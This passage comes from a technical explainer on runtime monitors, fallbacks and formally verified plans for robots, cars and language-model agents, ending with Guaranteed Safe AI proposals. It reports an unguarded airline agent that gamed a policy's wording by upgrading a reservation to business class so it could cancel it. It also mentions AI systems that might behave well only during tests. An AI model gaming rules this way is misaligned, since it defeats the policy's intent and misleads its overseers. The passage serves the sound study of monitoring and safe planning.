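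Suppose the robot is following the plan *far, near*, and every trip uses 10 per cent more charge than in the model. For the far job, T requires c′ = c − 5. The robot leaves with 10 units and returns with 4.5 instead of 5, so the check fails. The charge is still above the limit of 2, but the near job would use 3.3 units and leave 1.2. The robot therefore replans from its measured charge and does the small job, which leaves 2.3.

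The new plan should also use new consumption figures. A robot that corrected its charge estimate but kept the old consumption figures would accept the near job with 5.1 units, expecting to finish with 2.1, but would finish with 1.8.

Now suppose the model is wrong only about the near job. The far job uses exactly 5 units, the check passes, and the robot sets off for the near customer with 5.0 units left and returns with 1.7. The monitor then reports a mismatch, but the robot has already broken the limit.

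A passed check therefore covers only the steps taken so far, and the next step can still depart from the model. If the first state meets the starting conditions and every step so far satisfies T, trace inclusion holds for this run up to now, and so does everything the solver proved about all executions of the plan.

### ModelPlex

The robot's model is easy to check because each action changes the charge by a fixed amount. A model of a car or a water tank contains differential equations, which a monitor can't check by substituting two readings. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for converting such a model into a formula that a monitor can evaluate.

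Their example is a tank that holds at most m litres. At least once every ε seconds, the controller measures the level x and sets the net flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The model allows any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε, the flow that would just fill the tank in ε seconds. A proof shows that in this model the level always stays between 0 and m. ModelPlex then derives the following monitor, where a plus sign marks values after the step and t⁺ is the time the step took:

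−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The derivation starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the first reading to the second. A theorem prover simplifies this statement in stages:

1. It replaces the model's endless loop with a single pass, because the monitor will repeat the check in every cycle.
2. It replaces the differential equation with its solution, here x + ft.
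3. It eliminates the remaining quantifiers, which leaves plain arithmetic.

The final formula implies the initial statement, so the monitor may reject a run that fits the model but never accepts one that doesn't. The computationally intensive reasoning happens before the system runs, and the time to evaluate the formula grows linearly with its length.

The theorem about this monitor has the same form as the argument for the delivery robot. If the model is provably safe, the first state meets the starting conditions, and every pair of consecutive readings passes the monitor's check, then the current state is safe.

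With m = 10 and ε = 2, a flow of 0.5 should raise the level from 5 to 6 in two seconds. If a faulty valve lets in 0.8, the reading is 6.6 and the monitor detects the fault while the tank still has room. If the level starts at 9, the same fault raises it to 10.6, and the monitor detects the fault only after the tank has overflowed. A monitor that checked only whether x ≤ m would be worse, because it could never raise an alarm before an overflow.

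Mitsch and Platzer therefore add two monitors that run before an action takes effect:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | After a step | Could the model have produced the observed change? |
| Controller monitor | Before the chosen action takes effect | Does the proved model allow this action here? |
| Prediction monitor | Before the chosen action takes effect | Will the system stay safe until the next check, even if the world departs from the model by up to a stated amount? |

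The controller monitor would stop a flow of 1 at a level of 9.5, where the highest permitted flow is 0.25. The program that chose the flow does not need its own proof, because the monitor replaces any forbidden choice with a safe one. Platzer describes the same arrangement for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and the monitor limits its choices.

Only the prediction monitor accounts for physical errors that have not happened yet, and it works only if their size is limited. If the world could depart from the model by any amount between two readings, no monitor could guarantee safety.

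Evaluating the formula on a computer can also introduce errors, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers. ModelPlex uses intervals that are certain to contain the exact values, which makes the monitor slightly stricter. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, a system by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues that extends the proof to the executable program, including its interval arithmetic.

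### Imprecise sensors

Sensor readings would almost never satisfy the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, because no sensor is exact. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) adapts the method to sensors whose readings may be off by up to Δ. Its monitor checks whether some pair of true values, each within Δ of its reading, would fit the model.

This check is weaker, so the designer has to compensate with a stronger proof. Before the system runs, they have to show that the controller's choices are safe for *every* possible true value within Δ of the reading.

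Comparing only two readings at a time can miss a slow drift. If the robot's gauge is accurate to within 0.1 units, the measured change between two readings can differ from the predicted change by up to 0.2 without contradicting the model. If each trip uses 0.15 units more than predicted, every check may pass, even though the excess reaches 1.5 units after ten trips. The gauge still gives the charge to within 0.1, but the robot gets no warning that its plans underestimate the energy each trip uses.

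The remedy is to carry forward a range of possible true values. In an example from the paper, an aircraft measures the speed of another, which the model treats as constant, with Δ = 0.1. Suppose the readings are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75:

| Reading | Range from this reading | Range from all readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | none |

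Each reading is within 0.2 of the previous one, so comparing consecutive readings reveals no inconsistency. But no constant speed fits all three, so the monitor that keeps the history raises an alarm at the third. For a quantity that changes, the monitor shifts the range by the predicted change before it adds the next reading.

Both versions assume that the sensor meets its specification. A gauge that always read 1 unit too high would pass every check on *far, near*, because it would still measure each change in charge correctly. The robot would finish with a reading of 2 and a true charge of 1.

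### Time to react and a way back

To protect the robot on the near job, the monitor has to read the gauge during the trip. Suppose the customer is halfway through the round trip, and each leg really uses 1.65 units instead of 1.5. The obvious fallback is to turn back. After a fraction p of the outward leg, the robot has 5 − 1.65p units left and needs another 1.65p to get home, so turning back works only if

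5 − 1.65p − 1.65p ≥ 2

This gives p ≤ 0.91. If the robot discovers the problem at the customer's door, it has 3.35 units and will get home with 1.7, and no action can save the limit. A useful monitor therefore has to detect the problem early enough, have a fallback action ready, and intervene in a state from which that action still works. In terms of charge, the robot may continue only if

charge now ≥ 2 + charge used before it can react + charge the fallback uses

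If the gauge may be wrong, the charge on the left has to be the lowest one compatible with the reading.

Waiting for proof of a mismatch may take too long. At p = 0.91, the robot has used only 0.14 units more than predicted, and a gauge accurate to 0.1 might show an excess of as little as 0.04. A prediction monitor instead allows from the start for the return trip using 10 per cent extra. With this gauge and continuous checks, it turns the robot round when p is between 0.85 and 0.91.

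But this monitor will also interrupt trips that would have succeeded. If the near job actually uses 3 units, the robot reaches the customer with 3.5 and could return with exactly 2. The monitor allows 1.65 for the return, which would leave 1.85, so it turns the robot back before it arrives. A robot that follows *far, near* under this monitor keeps its charge above 2 but never delivers the second parcel. A plan therefore still needs enough slack to finish without triggering the monitor.

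Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove when a fallback restores safety, and the result depends on what went wrong. A bad command does no harm if the monitor discards it before it reaches the motors, but a physical deviation has already happened by the time the monitor detects it. For physical deviations, the theorem shows that a fallback would have kept the system safe if it had taken over when the deviation began and the world had behaved as modelled from then on. Neither condition is certain to hold in practice. The fault that triggers the fallback may well affect the fallback too. For example, ice that makes a car skid also makes emergency braking less effective.

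Stopping isn't always available as a fallback. In the paper's flight example, an aircraft avoids another by circling, which the model allows only when the other aircraft's relative position and course make it safe.

### Several candidate models

After a failed check, the robot knows that its model is wrong but not which model is right. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, prepare for this by giving the system several models in advance, each with its own safety proof and ModelPlex monitors. In every cycle, the system does the following:

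1. It discards each model that the last observation contradicts.
2. It lists the actions that are safe under all the remaining models.
3. It chooses one of them by reinforcement learning.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with three models, in which trips use 0, 10 or 30 per cent more charge than the original figures. The far job is safe under all three, and the reading afterwards shows which one is right:

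| Extra use | Charge after the far job | Best safe second action | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | near, ending with 2.0 | 11 |
| 10% | 4.5 | small, ending with 2.3 | 9 |
| 30% | 3.5 | wait | 7 |

A fixed two-step plan that had to be safe under all three models could earn only 7. The robot earns more by discarding the models that turn out to be false. The paper also describes a version that favours informative actions to eliminate false models sooner.

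The safety theorem assumes that one of the models is accurate. If trips really used 20 per cent more, the reading after the far job would be 4.0 and the robot would discard all three models. In the published algorithm, this removes every restriction, because an action counts as safe unless it is unsafe under a remaining model, so a designer has to treat an empty set of models as an alarm. The basic algorithm also never restores a discarded model, although a model that was wrong in the morning may be right in the afternoon, for example when the roads freeze.

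Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. An unknown factor multiplied the effect of the controls and changed at random between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps each, the method had no safety violations. It had 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method that started from a single model, and earned more reward.

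In a second simulation, a car had to cross a junction occupied by another car and then avoid a pedestrian, who might stay on the pavement or step onto a crossing. The program restored the full set of models when the second task began, so that conclusions from the first could not make the car less cautious. In both simulations, the candidates included the correct model by design, so the results support the theorem but don't show how often designers would think of the correct model for a real road.

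### Learning a monitor from data

Producing candidate models and their proofs takes expert work. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead learn a model from simulated runs and use it to estimate the probability of an accident within the next few steps. In one example, an aircraft is about to land while vehicles cross the runway, and its cameras report the vehicles' positions with some error.

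The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between states that the monitor cannot see and produces an observation in each. The data give only a rough estimate of the probability of each move, so the model stores a range. If the chance that a vehicle enters the runway is between 0.1 and 0.3, the monitor uses whichever value in that range makes the overall risk highest.

If the true probabilities all lie within their ranges, the estimated risk is never lower than the best estimate possible from the same observations. As the number of simulated runs grows, the ranges converge to the true probabilities, provided the designer has chosen the right set of states. After any finite number of runs, a range may still miss the true value.

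In a test where one robot watches another to avoid a collision, a monitor that stored single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the new monitor almost never did. The new monitor also came closer to the best possible estimates than two methods that learn from observations without a model.

It did less well when the researchers withheld some of the state variables. In one such test, on a version of snakes and ladders, it underestimated a significant number of risks, although fewer than the monitor with single probabilities. Larger models also caused problems. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the best possible one, and on one with 21,520 states the test did not finish within 12 hours.

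For a version of the collision problem with 2,161 states, the monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the version with single probabilities. That is fast enough for many robots. The designer still has to choose the risk level that triggers an alarm and a look-ahead period long enough for the fallback. For example, a robot that takes six steps to stop needs a warning at least six steps before a collision.

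### A planner that keeps planning

A solver's proof about a plan applies only to that plan. A robot that replans after every step takes just the first step of each plan, and it can reach a state from which no valid plan exists, even if every earlier plan was valid and the model was exact.

Take the earlier robot that is paid on reaching the far customer, with separate actions for going out (2 units), waiting there (1 unit per step) and coming back (3 units). It plans two steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again:

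| Charge | Best two-step plan | Predicted charges | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | near, out | 10, 7, 5 | near |
| 7 | small, out | 7, 5, 3 | small |
| 5 | out, wait | 5, 3, 2 | out |
| 3 | none | | |

All three plans are safe for two steps, and no other two-step plan earns more, though *wait, out* earns the same in the third row. The robot is then away from the depot with 3 units, too few to return or to wait for two steps.

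Control engineers call the missing property recursive feasibility, which means that if the planner has a valid plan now, it will have one every time it plans in the future. Requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of safe states that the robot can always stay in, guarantees this property. Suppose a valid plan a1, …, ak ends in such a set. After the robot carries out a1, the planner can add an action b that keeps the robot in the set, so a2, …, ak, b is a valid plan for the next round. The same argument applies to every later round.

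With this requirement, the robot could not choose *small, out* in the second row, because it would end away from the depot with only 3 units, and it needs 5 to return with 2 left. It could choose *out, back* instead, which earns 7 and ends at the depot.

The argument assumes that the old plan still works from the state the robot actually reaches. If the robot starts with 7 units and uses 2.2 on the trip out, it has 4.8 left, and a return trip that uses 3.3 would leave 1.5. To allow for up to 10 per cent extra consumption, the designer has to require the robot to have at least 5.3 units left whenever it is away from the depot, and accept only plans that work for every amount in that range. Fulton and Platzer assume the corresponding property for their method without proving it, namely that in every state at least one action is safe under all the remaining models.

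Recursive feasibility doesn't ensure progress either. A robot can have a valid plan at every step and never finish a job, like the earlier agent that kept postponing its goal.

### When the solver is too slow

A valid plan is useless if the solver finds it too late. The rest of the old plan helps here too. If the solver hasn't finished when the robot must act, the robot takes the next action of the old plan, and the solver tries again in the next round. The solver should plan from the state the robot will be in when the answer is due, since the robot may have moved by then.

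In this arrangement, a slow solver reduces reward but not safety, as long as the model errors stay within the range the plan allows for. If a monitor has detected a larger error, the rest of the old plan may be unsafe. The robot then needs a fallback that depends on fewer assumptions, such as stopping where it is.

The plans of Leofante and colleagues' factory robots sometimes needed adjusting during execution. After such a change, the proof that the original plan was optimal no longer applies to what the robots do. Z3 can take half a minute or more to produce a new proof, which is a long pause when planning and exploration together may last only 20 minutes.

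The robustness envelopes of Cashmore and colleagues could reduce the number of such pauses, because the robots would call the solver only when a delay falls outside the plan's safe range. While the solver runs, the robots could follow a plan from a fast heuristic planner, as long as that plan passed the same safety checks.

### Checking a driving planner

An engineer can also model-check the planner itself, together with a model of its surroundings. The result covers every decision the planner makes in that model, however often it replans. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (König, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2024) describes such a project at Bosch, Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the Italian research institute FBK.

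The planner decides when a car on a motorway should change lanes. The team's software translated more than 1,000 lines of its C++ code into a model and combined this with a model of the traffic. The model checker nuXmv, which uses SAT and SMT solvers, then looked for any sequence of events in which the car hit a vehicle in front of it. The traffic model made several assumptions:

- The road has three straight lanes, all in the same direction.
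- The car's sensors and controls are perfect.
- Time advances in steps of one second.
- In each step, every other car can brake at up to 8 m/s², accelerate at up to 6 m/s², or start or abandon a lane change.
- The other cars never make a collision unavoidable. The car can always prevent one by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s².

The checker found two faults. In the first, the planner tracked only the nearest vehicle ahead in each lane. That vehicle pulled out of the lane and accelerated while another, further ahead, braked hard. The planner treated the road ahead as clearing, accelerated and caused a crash one second later. Tracking two or three vehicles would not solve the problem, because a longer row of cars could leave the lane and expose a stationary one. The car needs to keep enough distance to brake even in the worst case.

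In the second fault, the planner checked that the middle lane was free and signalled, but waited two steps before moving. In the meantime, a car from the third lane merged into the same gap. The planner checked only one lane across, so it didn't detect the other car.

Bounded model checking was much faster than the unbounded kind, which can also prove that no collision is possible at any later time:

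| Other cars | Bounded, average time | Unbounded, average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about a minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about a minute or less | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | about 2 minutes or less | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | about 2 minutes or less | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | – |

These runs all ended with a collision, and the averages leave out runs that the team had to abort, some after days or weeks. The figure for four cars comes from a single unbounded run. Small changes to the planner could double or triple the time. The bounded check was still fast enough to run whenever a developer proposed a code change. However, the checker kept returning essentially the same collision until someone fixed the fault. The team found two different collisions in one version only by forbidding the car to change lanes in one of the searches.

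The team could not publish the real planner, so they wrote a simplified one of about 100 lines with the same two faults. After they corrected the simplified planner, nuXmv proved that, in the traffic model, the vehicle it controls never hits a vehicle in front.

König and colleagues write that it is unclear what such a proof means for a real car. It would apply only if the traffic model included everything that real traffic, sensors and brakes can do, but the model leaves out sensor errors and drivers who make a collision unavoidable. The two collisions are easier to trust, because the team replayed both in a simulator with the full driving software and the car crashed there too.

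## Verified plans in language-model agents and in proposals for AI with guarantees

In the examples so far, people wrote the transition model and a solver found the plan. A language model can now do either job from a request in ordinary language. If it writes the formula for the solver, the solver's answer is correct for that formula, but the formula may not match the request.

Suppose a manager asks a language model to plan three steps for the delivery robot "without letting the battery run flat". The charge limit of 2 appears only in the robot's manual, so the language model writes the constraint as c ≥ 0. The solver returns *far, near, small*, worth 13, and proves that no plan earns more. The robot finishes with a charge of 0, below the limit. Neither replaying the plan against this formula nor checking the proof would reveal the mistake.

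### Travel planning with Z3

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, had language models encode planning problems for Z3. They used TravelPlanner, a set of requests for trips within the United States that specify dates, cities, a budget and preferences for transport, food and accommodation. Only 4.4 per cent of the plans GPT-4 wrote by itself met every requirement, compared with 10 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview. Both models are old, so these figures don't show what current models can do alone.

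The method of Hao and colleagues has four steps:

1. The language model turns the request into instructions in ordinary language, such as "the first journey is on day 0 and the last is on day 2".
2. It turns each instruction into code that looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and adds constraints to the formula.
3. Z3 searches for a plan that meets all the constraints.
4. If there is none, Z3 returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. The language model uses it to suggest a change to the request.

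The table shows the results for 1,000 test requests, all of which had a solution:

| Language model | Returned a plan | Plan met every requirement | Correct share of returned plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.4% | 93.9% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 91.5% | 90.2% | 99% |
| Mistral-Large | 69.9% | 67.8% | 97% |

Every row used the same solver, so the 26-percentage-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large comes almost entirely from the translation. Z3 exceeded its 30-minute limit on only 1.3 per cent of the requests.

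The two middle columns help separate the two kinds of encoding error described earlier. A formula that leaves out a requirement can produce a wrong plan, which a user may notice. One that is too strict can make Z3 report that a feasible trip is impossible. The code may also fail to run. Missing plans were far more common than wrong ones for all three models.

Small changes to the translation step had large effects. GPT-4's success rate on a separate set of 180 requests fell from 93.3 to 86.7 per cent when another language model reworded its instructions and examples without changing the task. When GPT-4 first entered each request into a fixed form, its success rate on the 1,000 test requests rose from 90.2 to 97 per cent, the best in the paper for that set.

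A claim that a plan is optimal also depends on the translation. Hao and colleagues also tested the system on 25 warehouse problems that required an optimal plan. It returned a plan for 21, but only 18 of those were optimal. All 21 would have been optimal if the formulas had been correct and the searches had been completed.

The solver was most useful when the request was impossible. For 39 international trip requests that could not be met, the language model proposed changes, and some of the simulated users refused to give up a particular requirement. The system found a feasible trip within ten rounds in 78.6 per cent of cases on average, compared with 25.2 per cent without the solver. Feasible here means that the trip satisfies the changed request, so it may be to a different city.

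### Asking the user to check the formula

One way to catch translation errors is to show the user what the formula means. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns the user's rules into formulas, then translates them back into ordinary language for the user to confirm or correct. A model checker then compares the language model's plan with the confirmed rules. In one example, a counsellor must escort family members to another room one at a time without leaving certain pairs alone together.

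In a study by Lee and colleagues, the 12 participants were more satisfied and rated the quality of the plans higher. These ratings do not measure how many faulty rules the participants caught. Some faults are easy to miss in ordinary language, such as the earlier confusion between "more than 2" and "at least 2".

### Tool contracts as a transition model

Many language-model agents act by calling tools, programs that, for example, look up a booking, pay a refund or write a file. A tool contract states what must be true before a call (the precondition) and what will be true of its result (the postcondition). The robot's far job could be a tool whose precondition is a charge of at least 7 and whose postcondition is that the charge has fallen by 5.

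A set of contracts can replace the transition model, but it usually describes less than the model does. The robot's T fixes the next value of every variable, whereas a refund tool's contract might specify only that the tool returns a confirmation number and omit that it also closes the customer's account. A plan can therefore satisfy every contract and still have effects that nobody modelled.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system that verifies a language model's plan against tool contracts and policy rules before the agent calls any tool. An airline's policy, for example, allows an agent to cancel a reservation only if the customer has not yet flown any part of it. As a formula about the agent's calls, this becomes:

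for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and found no flights flown

A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's documents. People then check the drafts against the policy clause by clause, correcting them and adding what is missing. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 98 rules in total. Agents can reuse the rules for every task of the same kind. A translation error can therefore affect many tasks, but people have more time to find it than they would if each request needed a new formula.

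### Verifying every path

In Soteria, a plan is a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose arrows are tool calls, each with a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent can take that arrow. Because the guards depend on the results of earlier calls, such a plan is a policy in the sense used earlier. A simple plan for a cancellation request might be:

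1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3. For each stage s, it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known about the plan's variables at that point. A guard adds its condition to the formula, and a tool call adds its postcondition. Soteria then checks three things:

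| Check | What Dafny has to prove | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Σ(s) and the guard together imply the tool's precondition | The plan could pay a refund of less than zero |
| Progress | Σ(s) can be true, and whenever it is true, at least one guard holds | A result leaves the agent with no arrow to take |
| Policy | Every rule holds on every path to an end of the plan | The plan cancels without checking for flown flights |

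The policy check rejects the cancellation plan above. Dafny logs the calls on each path, and the log for the path that ends in a cancellation contains no check for flown flights, so the plan fails the rule. Soteria sends the failed rule back to the language model, which can revise the plan up to eight times.

Under the policy from the traffic example, the robot does the far job, then does the near job if its charge is 5 or the small job if its charge is 4. This policy would fail the progress check if the contract for the far job allowed the charge to fall to 3, because neither guard would hold. Dafny would reject the plan, and the designer would have to add a third branch, such as waiting.

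This is deductive verification rather than a bounded search for a witness. Dafny proves the conditions for every path and every tool result that the contracts allow, so the plan cannot rely on a lucky result. The proof also needs no horizon, because Soteria rejects plans with loops, so every path ends. But Soteria does not guarantee optimality, and a valid plan may still exist even if all the language model's attempts fail.

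He and colleagues reduced the number of failed attempts by dividing plans into parts. Cancelling a reservation and paying a refund can be separate sub-plans, each with its own contract and proof, and a larger plan then uses them like tools. In one comparison, 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans passed all the checks, compared with 38 of 60 without.

### Checking each call

Language models do not always follow instructions, and a verified plan gives no protection if the agent ignores it. Soteria therefore has a runtime monitor that blocks any proposed call that would violate the preconditions or rules. After each call, the monitor checks whether the result satisfies the postcondition. If it does not, the contract is wrong, and Soteria stops the task because the plan's proof may be wrong too.

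Blocking individual calls cannot enforce rules about what the agent must do later. One such rule requires the agent to read a file after writing it, to check that the contents are correct. No single call breaks this rule, so a monitor can detect the omission only at the end of the run. A verified plan includes the required read from the start and also shows the agent how to continue after a blocked call.

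He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 requests to an airline, 114 to a shop, and 43 computer tasks such as editing documents. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other safeguards, one that used a language model to judge each call and two that checked calls against fixed rules. With Soteria, 100 per cent of tasks followed the rules in every test. The best result for any alternative was 93 per cent.

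The table shows the best alternative's success rate before the arrow and Soteria's after it. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

| Language model | Airline | Shop | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0% | 20.2 → 35.1% | 2.3 → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0% | 38.6 → 45.6% | 2.3 → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0% | 31.6 → 56.1% | 4.7 → 9.3% |
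| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0% | 46.5 → 90.4% | 11.6 → 18.6% |

The gains ranged from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, and the largest was for Claude Opus 4.6 on the shop tasks. Without a plan, the model often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change.

### What 100 per cent conformance means

Soteria's perfect conformance score is not very surprising, because its monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used for scoring. When they removed the monitor but kept the verified plans, conformance on the airline tasks fell to 80 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini and 58 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The guarantee therefore comes mainly from the monitor checking each call, while the plans help the agent finish the task.

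He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while examining the results. This is a sensible way to improve the rules, but it shows that the earlier human review had missed errors, and some may remain.

In one airline task, an unguarded agent exploited the wording of a rule. It had to cancel two reservations, and it upgraded one of them to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. The benchmark gave it full marks. Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had also skipped the check for flown flights. But Soteria's formal rule allows customers to cancel business-class reservations, so by itself it would not stop an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, checked for flown flights and then cancelled. He and colleagues write that the airline's policy does not permit this workaround, so another rule would have to exclude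 it.

Soteria's improvement in success is also limited. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three revisions per plan instead of eight, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8 per cent, against 48 per cent for one of the rule-based monitors, and the margins of error overlapped. On the computer tasks, unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent, more than Soteria's 18.6 per cent, though it broke a rule in most of them. Soteria also cost about four times as much per airline task as the unguarded agent with GPT-5.4-mini, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

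### Planning without knowing what the tools will return

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller part in the planning. An ordinary program translates the list of tools into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The language model only identifies the results the user wants, and a classical planner works out which tool calls are needed and in what order.

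Tool outputs are unknown during planning, so the planner's model records only whether a value is available. Suppose a user wants the weather in Paris and Nice on Monday and in Nice on Tuesday. The planner returns five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. The agent needs seven calls, because the second city and the second day need their own lookups. A language model adds the two missing lookups during execution, and a program checks that the rest of the plan is still valid.

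If the search finishes without finding a plan, no sequence of calls that passes the program's checks can fulfil the request. The reasoning is the same as for OMTPlan's abstract suffix, because the simplified model allows everything that the checks allow. But the proof covers only the tools as the list describes them. If a tool returns a useful value that its description doesn't mention, the planner may wrongly report a possible request as impossible. The search also stops if it reaches 2,048 states, which doesn't prove that no plan exists.

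A plan's validity guarantees little about the values in each call. Once the agent has coordinates for Paris, the model records only that coordinates are available, so a forecast for Nice that used them would still fit the plan. Every value must have a source in the conversation or in a tool's response, but a language model has to judge whether the value is right. It does so after the call, which is too late if the call has cancelled the wrong order.

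On four benchmarks, the method scored up to 28.9 percentage points higher than an agent that chose each call as it went along. Replacing the planner with a language model lowered scores by 4.4 to 16.8 points for two openly available models. With the stronger GPT-5 mini, the difference ranged from almost nothing to 4.8 points. Better language models may therefore reduce a planner's practical advantage, but they would still not provide its proof that a request is impossible.

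### Checking a plan while the model is still thinking

Language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer can find a valid plan and then abandon it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, observed this in a test where a lift has to carry passengers. In 84.4 per cent of the runs where their largest model failed, it had already reached a valid plan during its reasoning.

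The system pauses the model at words such as "wait" and prompts it to write down its current plan. The plan checker VAL then tests this plan. If the plan is valid, the system stops and returns it. If the plan is safe but incomplete, the model continues. If the plan breaks a condition, the system reports to the model which action failed and why. If the same fault appears three times in a row, the system prompts the model to start again.

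Over 500 problems, this raised the success rate of the largest model from 82.8 to 93.2 per cent, and to 98.4 per cent when further attempts were allowed after a failure. However, the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 500. The method makes more sense where a checker exists but a planner does not, as in the household simulator that Xu and colleagues also used. Success there rose from 34 to 52 per cent, or to 61 per cent with further attempts.

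Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds relative to the task description supplied to VAL and assumes that VAL is correct. It does not cover a misunderstanding of the task, facts missing from the description, or failures of perception and physical execution. They add that the plans may contain unnecessary actions.

The five language-model systems therefore support different claims:

| System | Who writes the formal description | What it can claim about a plan | Can it show that no plan exists? |
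|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | A language model, for each request | The plan satisfies the formula | Yes, for that formula |
| Lee and colleagues | A language model, with checks by the user | The plan obeys the rules the user confirmed | No |
| He and colleagues | A language model, with checks by people | Every path obeys the contracts and rules | No |
| Shrestha and colleagues | A program, from the list of tools | The order of calls is valid, and no shorter plan exists in the simplified model | Yes, for the tools as described |
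| Xu and colleagues | Someone supplies it in advance | The plan is valid for that description | No |

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from individual plans to powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI system's actions could affect its surroundings. It corresponds to the transition model.
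- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It corresponds to the hard constraints.
- A verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. The designer can also use several world models and give each a probability. Suppose the delivery robot's three candidate models from earlier, with 0, 10 and 30 per cent extra consumption, have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The risk of falling below the charge limit is then the total probability of the models in which the plan fails:

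| Plan | Reward | Models in which it fails | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| far, near | 11 | 10% and 30% extra | 40% |
| far, small | 9 | 30% extra | 10% |
| near, small | 6 | none | 0% |

These risks assume that one of the three models is right. If there is a 1 per cent chance that all three are wrong, the designer can promise only that the risk for *near, small* is at most 1 per cent. For *far, small*, the limit becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10, or 10.9 per cent. A better verifier cannot reduce the chance that all three models are wrong.

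The main argument for the proposal is that a proof covers every situation in the world model, whereas testing covers only the situations that someone has tried. The verifier also checks what the AI system proposes to do, so users need not trust the system or understand how it works. This could matter a great deal if AI systems become too complex for people to inspect, or learn to behave well only during tests.

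The effort of writing proofs has long been the main obstacle to using them, but it also seems to be falling, judging by Philipp's AI-written proofs. If AI agents can write proofs for larger systems, people could concentrate on whether the world model and the specification are right.

### Can anyone write the world model?

Critics doubt that most dangers from advanced AI can be modelled adequately. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a theorem prover could use. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough to prove much about its future.

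Some proposals would need a formal model of biology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the work of building one to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and points out that scientists do not understand the role of much of our genetic material. A proof that a molecule is harmless would need to cover effects nobody has discovered.

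*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this objection. It says that a world model need not be complete, and that its level of detail should depend on the specification and on how people will use the system. Where possible, the model should allow everything that can really happen, even if it also allows things that cannot, because a safety proof then carries over to the world. The robot's designer, for example, can cover wind, tyre pressure and the age of the battery with a single range of energy consumption.

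This reply works only if the range still lets the system do something useful. Allowing for up to 70 per cent extra consumption cut the delivery robot's best four-step reward from 12 to 5. For an AI system that designs drugs or advises millions of people, a model that includes every effect science cannot rule out might make every useful action look unsafe. The disagreement is therefore largely about particular uses. A battery, a chip or a computer program has a limited number of relevant properties, and engineers can often bound them. No one has shown how to bound the effects of a new organism or a persuasive argument.

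Harm is difficult to specify even when the world model is good. "The charge never falls below 2" refers to one number, but "the system harms no one" depends on which effects count as harm and who is responsible for them. The airline agent's upgrade shows how a precise rule can miss what its author wanted, and a more capable system could search for such gaps far more thoroughly. The proposal allows several specifications at once, which helps if one covers a harm that the others miss, but not if they all miss it.

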